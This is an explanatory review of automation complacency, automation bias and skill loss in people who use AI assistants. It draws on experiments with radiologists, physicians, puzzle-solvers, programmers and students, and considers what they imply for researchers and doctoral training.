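Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than one should because it is usually right. It is difficult to say how much one should check. Some researchers diagnose complacency only when someone has missed a failure, which Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) consider somewhat circular in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*. Others compare how often a person checks with how often it would be best to check. This second test is better because someone who checks one answer in twenty is not complacent if that is enough.

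The first experimental evidence came from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty non-pilots did four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator. They kept the aircraft on track and managed its fuel by hand, while a program monitored for system malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. The program's reliability stayed either high or low throughout for some participants, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

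After about 20 minutes, people working with a program whose reliability stayed constant were much worse at detecting its failures than people working with one whose reliability varied. The steady record seems to have given them less reason to check. But when monitoring was the participants' only task, they caught failures very efficiently, and the program's reliability made no difference. So people were able to check the program, but neglected to do so when they had other tasks.

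Automation bias occurs in decisions, when a person follows automated advice despite contrary evidence (a commission error) or fails to act because the system gave no warning (an omission error). If the public-health student finds 30 coded transcripts correct and stops opening the rest, that is complacency. The student would make a commission error by approving "competing caring responsibilities" because the model proposed it, despite seeing that Mrs D. was still collecting her tablets after the funeral. If ninety patients stopped on one day and the student never asks why because the model did not flag it, that is an omission error.

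Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias and treated them as overlapping results of how people allocate attention. Earlier researchers had tended to see automation bias as a special case of the biases that affect all decisions, such as the anchoring that pulls coders towards a suggested label. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that automation bias also depends on what people look at.

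### Attention, workload and trust

People with several tasks tend to favour the ones they do by hand. In eye-tracking studies that Merritt and colleagues summarise, operators who missed the automation's errors had looked less at the part of the screen that would have revealed them. But moving this display to the middle of the screen did not eliminate complacency. People can look at something without attending to it, as the radiologists did when they looked straight at the gorilla.

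When automation frees people from other work, they don't necessarily use the freed attention for checking. Gouraud and colleagues describe a simulator study in which pilots had to land an aircraft. When more of the flying was automated and the pilots had nothing to do, they thought more about unrelated matters, although they could have been planning the rest of the flight.

People generally monitor a system less when they trust it more, though a heavy workload can draw them away even from one they distrust. Their trust also depends on which errors they see. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that an aid loses more trust by failing at an easy task than at a hard one, because people notice the easy failure. If so, when a model is nearly always right about ordinary interviews but sometimes wrong about strange ones, people will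 trust it too much on the strange ones.

Expertise protects only partly against this. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency. This is probably because knowing a subject helps someone recognise an error they are looking at, but doesn't prompt them to check for one. A senior researcher may also have more competing tasks than a student and more experience of the system being right.

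### How many errors get through

Checking less is not always a mistake, as some arithmetic shows. All the numbers in this example are invented.

If a model's accuracy is *r* and a person catches a share *d* of its errors, the share of answers that are wrong and stay wrong is (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*). Suppose an older model is right 90% of the time and its users catch 60% of its errors. Then 0.10 × 0.40, or 4%, of its answers are uncaught errors. If a newer model is right 99% of the time, and its users check less carefully and catch only 20% of its errors, the share falls to 0.01 × 0.80, or 0.8%. That is a fifth of the older model's share, despite much worse checking. Even if the users stopped checking altogether, only 1% of the newer model's answers would be wrong.

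Even if people check as carefully as before, *d* may fall because developers fix the easy errors first and leave subtler ones that a careful person would also miss. The number of uncaught errors can also rise while the rate falls, because people ask a better model more questions. If the rate drops from 4% to 0.8% while the number of answers grows from 1,000 to 10,000, uncaught errors rise from 40 to 80.

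Average accuracy also doesn't show where the errors are. For example, a model might be right about 99.5% of 950 ordinary cases but only 80% of 50 unusual ones.

| | Cases | Accuracy | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 950 | 99.5% | 4.75 |
| Unusual | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 98.5% | 14.75 |

The unusual cases make up 5% of the total but account for about two thirds of the errors (10 of 14.75). The system gets one in five of them wrong. A researcher who only wants to know the most common reason for stopping a drug can probably accept this, but it is a serious problem for one who did interviews to find people who don't fit the usual pattern.

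A routine spot check would probably not reveal it. A random sample of 50 of the 1,000 cases will contain 0.7 errors on average. There is nearly an even chance that it contains none, which would reasonably reassure the researcher. Checking 50 of the unusual cases would turn up about ten errors, but the researcher would have to know which cases are unusual, and the model may have given them ordinary labels.

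The 80% figure may understate the accuracy of current models in some fields. They do well on rare diseases that have a name and a literature, so the two accuracies might be much closer there. The example applies to unusual cases that the model handles less well, and which cases those are depends on the model and the task.

### Radiologists with a simulated assistant

The formula treats *d* as known, but researchers have to measure it by giving people wrong advice and seeing what they do. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists each rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system but was actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next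 40, 12 were wrong.

The table shows how often radiologists gave the correct rating, using figures from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group was right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The study compared mammograms that had right suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones. This does not show how the radiologists would have rated the same images alone, so some of the gap might come from differences between the images. Also, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, a far higher error rate than a hospital would knowingly accept.

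*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports a more favourable result for experts. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, which marked some harmless features as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with these features as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the false marks, but in only 7 with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With so few readings in each group, the study does not prove that experts are immune, but it counts against assuming that they are as easily misled as beginners.

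An AI system that misleads radiologists when it is wrong can still help them on balance if it is seldom wrong. Neither experiment gives much evidence on whether AI makes screening better or worse overall, but a Swedish mammography trial of about 106,000 women does. AI support raised the number of cancers detected from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut reading work by 44%, with no significant increase in cancers that appeared between screenings. Sánchez considers such benefits demonstrated in the settings studied, while the evidence of harm from reliance comes from smaller or weaker studies.

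### Puzzles with a rigged chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people use a chatbot when solving puzzles. In three experiments, they asked 1,372 people to answer seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In such questions, a wrong answer comes easily to mind. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

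Participants with access to the chatbot could consult it or ignore it. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and to give the tempting wrong answer to others, with a confident explanation. Shaw and Nave assigned correct and wrong answers to questions at random, and about half the answers were wrong.

In the first experiment, people without a chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. People with one got 71.0% right when it had the correct answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. They consulted it on slightly more than half the questions, and when they did, they followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. They also rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, although half the advice was wrong.

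Across the three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer adopted it 73.2% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny and treat it as their own. They also propose that AI is now a third system of thought, alongside fast intuition and slow deliberation. Wharton Executive Education (2026), summarising the work for managers, says this third system influences decisions today as much as the other two do. But the results can be explained without a third system. The experiments show that people often follow advice, including bad advice, as they would with a confident colleague.

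The 79.8% also overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were ones people tend to think of anyway, so some of those who "followed" it would have given the same answer alone. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all questions, including those where people didn't consult the chatbot. If all of this loss came from the 52.8% of questions where they did, accuracy on those questions fell by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528). That is a large effect, but it suggests that well under half of the people who adopted a wrong answer did so because of the chatbot.

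In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20.0% in the group without money or feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had not become suspicious of all advice. The experiment combined the money with the feedback, so it is unclear which mattered more.

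Parasuraman and Manzey claim that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, motivation and feedback reduced the bias considerably, but participants still followed most of the wrong advice. A 30-second time limit lowered people's accuracy. It is less clear whether it also made them more willing to follow wrong advice, because the second experiment found no reliable difference but an analysis of all three experiments found one.

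### Physicians and citations

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a question-answering system they built called CORA, which searches medical texts and cites passages for its answers. The participants were 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone first, then saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether each cited passage supported the answer, and could change their own answer. CORA's answers came from Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model, and its errors were real, which made the experiment somewhat less artificial than one with planted errors.

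The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. The overall gain combines these two behaviours, so Chanda and colleagues separated them using two measures from earlier work on appropriate reliance.

The rate of accepting correct advice is how often physicians who were wrong at first switched to CORA's answer when it was right. They switched in 110 of 171 such decisions, or 64.3%. The rate of resisting wrong advice is how often physicians who were right at first kept their answer when CORA was wrong. They kept it in 31 of 48 such decisions, or 64.6%. A physician who followed CORA only when it was right would score 100% on both rates, while one who always followed it would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

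Chanda and colleagues therefore conclude that the physicians distinguished good advice from bad and did not simply defer. But they call the physicians' reliance uncalibrated, because both rates changed sharply with the citations.

| | All decisions | At least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 110/171 (64.3%) | 93/121 (76.9%) | 17/50 (34.0%) |
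| Resisted wrong advice | 31/48 (64.6%) | 8/23 (34.8%) | 23/25 (92.0%) |

When CORA was wrong, the physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 decisions if a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, and in 2 of 25 if none did. A cited passage could discuss the relevant disease and drug without showing that the drug was correct for this patient, and physicians could not reliably tell this apart from real support.

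The citations may not have caused the physicians to change their minds, because Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. The physicians judged the support after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have been readier to see support for it. The instructions asked them to keep the two judgements separate, but people find that difficult. The groups are also small. With only 23 decisions, the true rate of resistance could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%.

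The study had no group that saw answers without citations, and the physicians answered written questions rather than treating patients. They also had a second look at every question, which might have improved their answers even without CORA's help. But a second look alone seems to have achieved little, since all 110 corrections came in decisions where CORA was right. In the 44 decisions where CORA and the physician were both initially wrong, no physician reached the right answer.

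Llama-4 Scout was not a leading model even at the time. GPT-5 with the same search system scored 93% on the larger set of questions from which Chanda and colleagues drew their sample. A better model would have given the physicians fewer wrong answers to resist, but the study doesn't show whether they would have resisted a smaller share of them.

### When deferring is sensible

Shaw and Nave say that deference is "not inherently irrational", although the word "surrender" makes it sound like a failing. Their results support this. With a chatbot that was wrong half the time, people averaged about 51% across the good and bad advice, compared with 46% alone. If their behaviour had stayed the same, they would have matched their score alone with a chatbot that was right only 36% of the time.

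The reason is that people were bad at these puzzles to begin with. In the third experiment, participants who received money and feedback were right 64.2% of the time without the chatbot and 63.3% with it, so the half-wrong chatbot no longer helped. Zhang and colleagues cite older research on automation that found a threshold of 70% to 75% accuracy, below which an aid can make people do worse than no aid, but this threshold must depend on how well people do without the aid.

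Chanda and colleagues' counts allow a similar comparison between what the physicians did and what they might have done.

| Policy | Correct answers out of 736 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep one's first answer | 521 | 70.8% |
| What the physicians did | 608 | 82.6% |
| Always take CORA's answer | 644 | 87.5% |
| Take whichever answer was right, if either was | 692 | 94.0% |

By this measure, the physicians would have done better to always accept CORA's answer than to judge for themselves when to accept it. They also seem to have been too suspicious of answers without supportive citations. In the 75 decisions where CORA's answer lacked such citations and only one of CORA and the physician was right, CORA was right in 50, but the physicians deferred to it in only 19. Similarly, in a trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and those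 without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Relying too little on AI can harm patients as much as relying on it too much.

The last row of the table supports keeping a human judge. Nobody can reach 94% by always following CORA's advice or never following it, and a physician who could tell its mistakes from its good advice would be very valuable. But adding a person who lacks that ability may only lower the score. The physicians also couldn't have known beforehand which policy would do best, because they would have needed to know how reliable CORA is on this kind of question.

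Checking also takes time. Bainbridge mentions a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. A check is worth making, roughly, if (1 − *r*) × *d* × *L* is greater than *t*, where *r* is the chance that the output is correct, *d* is the chance that the check catches an error if there is one, *L* is the time lost to an uncaught error, and *t* is the time the check takes.

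Suppose again, with invented numbers, that a check takes ten minutes and catches 60% of errors, and that each error that gets through takes 20 hours to fix. If the model is right 90% of the time, the check saves 72 minutes on average, so it is well worth making. At 99% it saves about seven minutes, which is less than the check takes, and a sensible researcher would skip it. But if an error would take 200 hours to fix, because the team has to redo its interviews, the check saves 72 minutes on average even at 99%. One would therefore expect a good researcher to accept some of a model's outputs unchecked and go over others line by line.

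However, *r* has to be the model's accuracy on the case at hand. With an accuracy of 80%, as on the unusual cases in the earlier example, the ten-minute check saves nearly two and a half hours. Someone who uses the average of 98.5% for every case will skip the checks most worth making. The error in complacency among researchers is perhaps best described as applying an estimate of the model's reliability, which may be correct overall, to cases it doesn't cover.

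It can be hard for an observer to tell sensible deference from inattention. Zhang and colleagues asked 36 students to sort shapes into two categories with the help of an aid, which in one condition was right 82% of the time. They excluded four students who did badly on the difficult shapes whenever this aid was wrong, because they thought these students had not been engaging with the task. That may be true, but a student who could not tell the difficult shapes apart would have been right to follow the aid, and would have produced the same data.

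### From clinics and puzzles to research

None of the experiments described here involved researchers doing research. The advice was wrong 50% of the time in the puzzles, 30% in the mammography test and 12.5% in the dermatology questions, far more often than one would expect from a current model on a routine task. A researcher who meets fewer errors will let fewer through. But someone who meets an error only once in several hundred answers has less reason to look for one, as Bainbridge's operators had, so a larger share of errors could get through than in the experiments.

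Participants also had a minute or two for each question and little at stake. Researchers have reputations to protect and can return to a result after a week, as the student who reread Mrs D.'s interview did, so they should be more likely to check. But people in the 1993 experiment neglected the automated task when they had other work, and researchers mostly use models to make time for other work. The scientists in Google's survey put most of the time they saved back into research, and whatever they did with that time competed with the model's output for their attention.

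People also rarely find out quickly whether a model's answer was right. In Shaw and Nave's study, only one group learned immediately whether an answer was right, and that group rejected the most wrong advice. A researcher may discover a mistaken line in a survival analysis only a year later, when another team gets a different result, or may never discover it. Someone can therefore use a model for a long time and judge its reliability largely by the errors obvious enough to notice.

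The experiment with physicians is the closest of the three to ordinary research, because scholars constantly read answers with citations attached. Suppose the public-health student asks a model why people stop taking blood-pressure drugs, and it replies that cost is the main reason, citing a paper. The student opens the paper, sees that it covers both topics, and moves on, believing the claim has been checked. But the paper may have shown only that some patients mention cost. The risk is therefore greatest for a conscientious reader in a hurry, who looks at the source but doesn't check whether it establishes the claim.

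The parallel is weaker for interpretation. Chanda and colleagues needed to know which answers were correct to calculate how often people accepted correct advice and resisted wrong advice. Readings of "I felt fine" have no answer key, and neither did the passages Schroeder and colleagues' coders labelled. Researchers can still apply these measures to the checkable parts of an analysis, such as whether a quotation is accurate or a patient mentioned the price, and it would be useful if more did.

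Using an AI agent is more like supervising the automated plant Bainbridge described than asking a chatbot to solve puzzles. An agent can clean a dataset, choose a model, fit it and draw the figures faster than a person can read the code. A student who gets the results can't follow each decision at that speed, and sees only that the survival curve slopes the right way and the sample size looks familiar. If the agent dropped forty patients with missing dates, the curve will look just as acceptable.

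## Skills lost through disuse and skills never acquired

A researcher can check whether an agent dropped forty patients by counting the rows before and after each step, but someone who has never seen a dataset lose patients may not think to do this. Researchers can be weak at cleaning data for two reasons. A professor who cleaned dozens of datasets in the 2010s but has since left the job to models may have become slow and uncertain at it. This is skill decay, the decline of an acquired skill through lack of practice. A public-health student may never have learned to clean a dataset, because a model has always done it for them.

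The professor is probably better off. People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, and the professor still knows that patients can go missing from datasets. The student may not know to look for them. Bainbridge described the same problem in factories in 1983. The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge thought they were relying on skills that nobody could expect later operators to have. Research is now in a similar position, since nearly everyone who supervises a doctorate learned to analyse data before a model could do it for them.

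### Why good work can hide a missing skill

Neither problem has to show in the finished work. Suppose that an expert catches 60% of a model's errors and a beginner 10%, and that neither spoils a correct answer. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the expert's final answers are 98% correct and the beginner's 95.5%. With a model that is right 99% of the time, the figures are 99.6% and 99.1%. The better the model, the harder it is to tell the two people apart by their work, even if the expert would get 90% right alone and the beginner 40%. (These numbers are invented.)

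Competitive programmers can submit equally good solutions whether they use AI to practise better or use it instead of practising. Yao (2026) studied this problem in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice site that does not enforce any limit on AI, from 2018 to 2025. Yao matched them with the entrants to two international contests that ban AI and supervise competitors in person. The results were consistent with the qualifying rounds letting in people who had practised with AI and keeping out people who had used it as a substitute. However, Yao did not assign the programmers to different ways of using AI, so the stronger ones may simply have used it differently.

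Like finished work, statistics on AI use reveal little about whether people could manage without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a May 2026 paper, points out that usage data cover huge numbers of people but mostly record them using skills they already have. Experiments can test whether people later manage without AI, but only on a small scale.

Long before language models, psychologists distinguished performance, which is how well someone does during practice, from learning, which is what they can still do afterwards. In an experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke (2006), students read a short passage and then either reread it or tried to write down what they remembered. The students who reread it recalled more than the others after five minutes (81% against 75%) but less after a week (42% against 56%).

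Effort seems to help partly because retrieving something from memory makes it easier to retrieve again. Working on a problem also shows learners what they don't know and makes them choose a method, which they don't have to do when they are given a finished answer. But difficulty isn't useful in itself, since a student who spends an afternoon looking for a missing bracket in their code learns very little statistics. Whether a model's help harms learning should therefore depend on which difficulties it removes.

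### Experts who stop practising

In 2018 the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues published a study of accountants who had relied for more than a decade on an automated accounting system that used conventional software rather than AI. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), when the accountants lost the system, they found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

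Some parts of a skill fade faster than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had sixteen airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less automation than usual. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the plane by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If research is similar, a professor who has delegated analysis for years might still write code fluently but be slower to notice that it is designed for the wrong question.

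The best-known evidence about AI and skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced an AI system, ENDO-AID, in late 2021. ENDO-AID is an image detector, not a language model, and marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination.

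Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without an AI detector in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, and a processor switched the detector on or off automatically according to the date. The adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer), fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

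A drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points), but other things changed that winter too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, and busier doctors may have looked less thoroughly. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors took to withdraw the endoscope, when they do much of the looking. The researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and the decline remained.

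Regression to the mean could also explain part of the decline. The two centres with the highest initial rates, 39.7% and 29.4%, fell by 12.1 and 8.4 percentage points, more than the other two. A centre with an unusually high rate in one period will probably have a lower rate in the next, regardless of any new equipment.

The results with the detector switched on make the study harder to interpret. In the later period, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had achieved without it in the autumn. A change in the patients would lower detection rates both with and without the detector, and so would a loss of skill that the detector only partly made up for. Budzyń and colleagues favour the second explanation. They add that, if they are right, randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of such detectors, because doctors in the control group have already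 lost skill from using them.

Even if the decline is real, "disuse" describes it poorly. The doctors did 648 of the later examinations without the detector and 734 with it, so they still had plenty of unaided practice. Three months is also a short time to forget something one has done for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without the detector. If so, the doctors had become complacent while using the tool and stayed that way without it, and they might break that habit quickly.

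Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, propose a more favourable explanation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can count on the detector may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or classifying growths. Another letter published alongside theirs gives more cause for concern, citing an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less over the image with AI assistance, as if they were waiting for the AI's marks. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for proper trials.

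Other studies of colonoscopy have not shown the same decline. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the research on deskilling inconsistent and mentions a prospective trial that found neither a loss nor a gain in skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another study, describes that study's result as reassuring. The Polish result is a good reason to run more studies, but it doesn't establish that AI makes experienced doctors worse.

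The Swedish mammography trial gives much stronger evidence, but about how well screening works with AI rather than whether radiologists lose skill by using it. Sánchez reports that in the full results, published in 2026, screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard reading by two radiologists. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared. These figures matter to a hospital that intends to keep using the AI. But the trial compared two groups of women screened during the same period. It did not test how well radiologists read alone before and after working with AI, so their unaided skill could have fallen, risen or stayed the same. If the same radiologists read for both groups, a loss of unaided skill would have made the AI look better.

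### Learners who never practise

It is easier to study experimentally how people fail to acquire a skill than how they lose one, because the experimenter can choose a skill that none of the participants have learned. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. The participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was writing a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. All of them could search the web, and half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write a complete solution if they asked.

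Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group that had the assistant during the tasks averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. Shen and Tamkin also give the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average, but everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

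The difference was largest on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code. The programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to break down the results by type of question, so the breakdown is weaker evidence than the overall result. Still, it counts against the idea that people can let a model write code and concentrate on checking it, because the assisted group had learned least about finding errors.

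More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, and the group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. Senior researchers, like students, can therefore fail to acquire a skill if they rely on AI when a project needs an unfamiliar method.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found that people had used the assistant in six ways.

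| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
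| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who asked only conceptual questions still ran into many errors, fixed them on their own, and scored about as well as the group without AI. The two people in the last row of the table let the assistant write their code and scored highest, because they then asked it questions until they understood the code. But all of these groups are small, and two people are too few to generalize from. The participants also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may already have been better programmers.

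A seemingly similar experiment had the opposite result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Half of the students were allowed to use AI, and about 70% of those did, nearly always ChatGPT with GPT-4o. All the students then took a test on the topic without AI.

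Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. On a surprise test a week later, they still scored 3.9 points higher than the others, who averaged 50.0%, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.068). They also wrote somewhat better essays without AI in that second session. However, some students broke the rules during the first test, more of them in the AI group, and excluding those who admitted it cuts the initial gain by almost half. Nobody broke the rules in the second test.

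A research assistant read the students' conversations with ChatGPT and sorted the students by how they had used it. About 61% of users had used it only as a tutor, mostly asking it to explain things. These students scored 0.34 standard deviations above the control group on the first test and 0.24 above a week later, so most of their gain lasted.

Another 9% had ChatGPT do the work for them. Graders rated their first essays 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's, an enormous difference. A week later, writing alone, these students did slightly worse than the control group on both the essay and the test. The drop in the quality of their essays is too large to be easily put down to chance, but 9% of users is only about six students, who had chosen to delegate. (Most of the remaining users had done some of each.)

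### What could reconcile the two experiments

Both experiments used GPT-4o, so a better model does not explain the difference. Time savings do not explain it either, because AI did not significantly reduce the time people spent on the work in either experiment.

The instructions and the pay probably mattered. Shen and Tamkin asked the programmers to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat $150. Contractor and Reyes told the students that their main task was to learn, and gave them a lottery ticket for each correct answer on the tests. This may be why most of the students who used ChatGPT asked it for explanations, while half of the programmers in the table had the assistant write or repair their code without trying much to understand it.

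The assistant also took over different work in the essay and programming tasks. Students with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching, and their test covered facts and mechanisms, which people can learn by reading. Programmers with AI met fewer errors, but had to find errors in their quiz. So AI removed the useful difficulty from the programming tasks, while it mostly removed work from the essays that the test didn't cover. Shen and Tamkin themselves removed a useless difficulty by adding hints about basic Python syntax for everyone, after people without AI got stuck on it in a pilot.

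Other experiments broadly fit this explanation. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 earlier studies of AI and learning, all of which tested learners without AI, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. They also found six experiments that steered some learners towards using AI for help with their own work, which raised later test scores in four of the six, including a trial of an AI tutor in school mathematics. Among Chinese secondary students, the AI users who finished their homework fastest accounted for most of the harm to exam scores. Those who took as long as students without AI did just as well in exams.

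A 2026 experiment by Autor and others tested patent lawyers, whose work is closer to research than the tasks in most of these studies. After using an AI drafting assistant, senior lawyers did better when working without it, but junior lawyers did not. One possible reason is that the senior lawyers knew enough to see why a draft was good.

A student may learn more about survival analysis by asking a current model to explain it than by using only a textbook, but may learn almost nothing about it by having an agent run the analysis. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to be worse for learning than the chatbot they tested. Their participants at least had to work out what to ask, and some spent several minutes writing one question.

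### Learning to be a researcher

Much of what a doctorate teaches is hard to test with a quiz. *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* (2026), an essay from Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology, describes the doctorate as an apprenticeship. Students learn to recognise a good question, choose a method for it, and tell when a result needs more work before publication. They learn this largely by doing research alongside people who already have these skills.

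The essay draws on conversations with scientists, some of whom compare AI to "a very good graduate student" that answers in minutes. Those scientists now bring it the half-formed ideas they once gave to a student. Suppose the public-health student's supervisor wonders whether patients stop their tablets less often if they live with somebody who also takes them. A few years ago the supervisor would have asked the student to look into it. The student might have spent two weeks on the question, discovered that pharmacy records don't show who lives with whom, and tried using shared addresses. Now the supervisor can ask an agent instead, and the student misses the lesson without having used AI.

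Students can miss the chance to learn a skill when their supervisor gives the work to an AI agent instead. This loss is easy to overlook because advice to students about using AI responsibly does nothing to prevent it. The supervisor has not over-relied on AI either, since the agent's answer may be good. Data & Society argues that involving students then stops being the ordinary way to get research done and becomes mentoring that someone has to choose despite the delay.

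One of the essay's examples is less convincing. An ecology student wanted to study how groups of fish behave around coral reefs, and used computer vision to track them. The software worked unevenly on underwater footage, so the project kept turning into an attempt to improve it. "I am an ecologist and I want to be an ecologist," she said. But her trouble came from a tool that did not work well enough, and a better one would have let her return to studying the fish.

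Some students have a supervisor who talks through every decision, while others get a short email twice a term. A model that can explain a method at any hour could help the neglected students, if they ask it for explanations.

Students' accounts support both the hopes and the worries. In *A Grey Literature Review of Graduate Students' Research Practices and Skills*, De Freitas, Alves and colleagues (2026) searched five Reddit forums for discussions of AI in computing-related postgraduate research. They found 1,383 posts and analysed 54 threads, 33 of them from 2026. Contributors mostly accepted using models but objected to people handing in output they had not inspected. One supervisor had received a bibliography in which four of the ten sources did not exist.

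De Freitas and colleagues give most prominence to the remark that "you can't outsource the struggle and still get the skill". The contributor who made it had seen junior engineers produce decent code by prompting and then fail when they had to debug something new. This observation matches the debugging result in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, although it concerns engineers in general and not doctoral students. Another contributor said that people who let a model replace a skill they should be developing become less able to tell whether its output is right, and so have to rely on it more.

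Some contributors had found ways to avoid this. One wrote the critical code, such as the code for evaluating results, by hand ("ugly" if necessary) and then had agents tidy and extend it. Others delegated only work they could have done themselves and could check. A few students with dyslexia, attention difficulties or other disabilities said that models helped them do research work they would otherwise struggle with, and for them, working without a model would add difficulty without teaching them anything.

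The Reddit comments are opinions, and some come from supervisors or people in industry. Reddit is anonymous, so nobody can confirm which commenters are students. Most of the comments about programming skills came from four threads. People are also more likely to post about a disaster than about an ordinary week in which the model helped. De Freitas and colleagues treat their findings as perceptions and leave measuring skills over time to future work.

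There are almost no direct measurements of researchers' skills. No published study appears to have tested researchers' unaided ability to criticise a paper, analyse data or interpret an interview before and after a year of working with language models, or to have compared researchers who trained with models to similar researchers who trained without them. The existing evidence is mostly researchers' survey answers and records of what they ask models to do. Even in medicine, much of the evidence is about doctors' worries. In a US survey that Scientific American reported in June 2026, 77% of physicians said they were concerned about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

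A study that required some doctoral students to work without AI would be difficult to run. The models would change several times before the students finished, and few students would agree to do without them for four years. Those who agreed might use them anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it, and about a quarter did in the next pilot despite explicit warnings.

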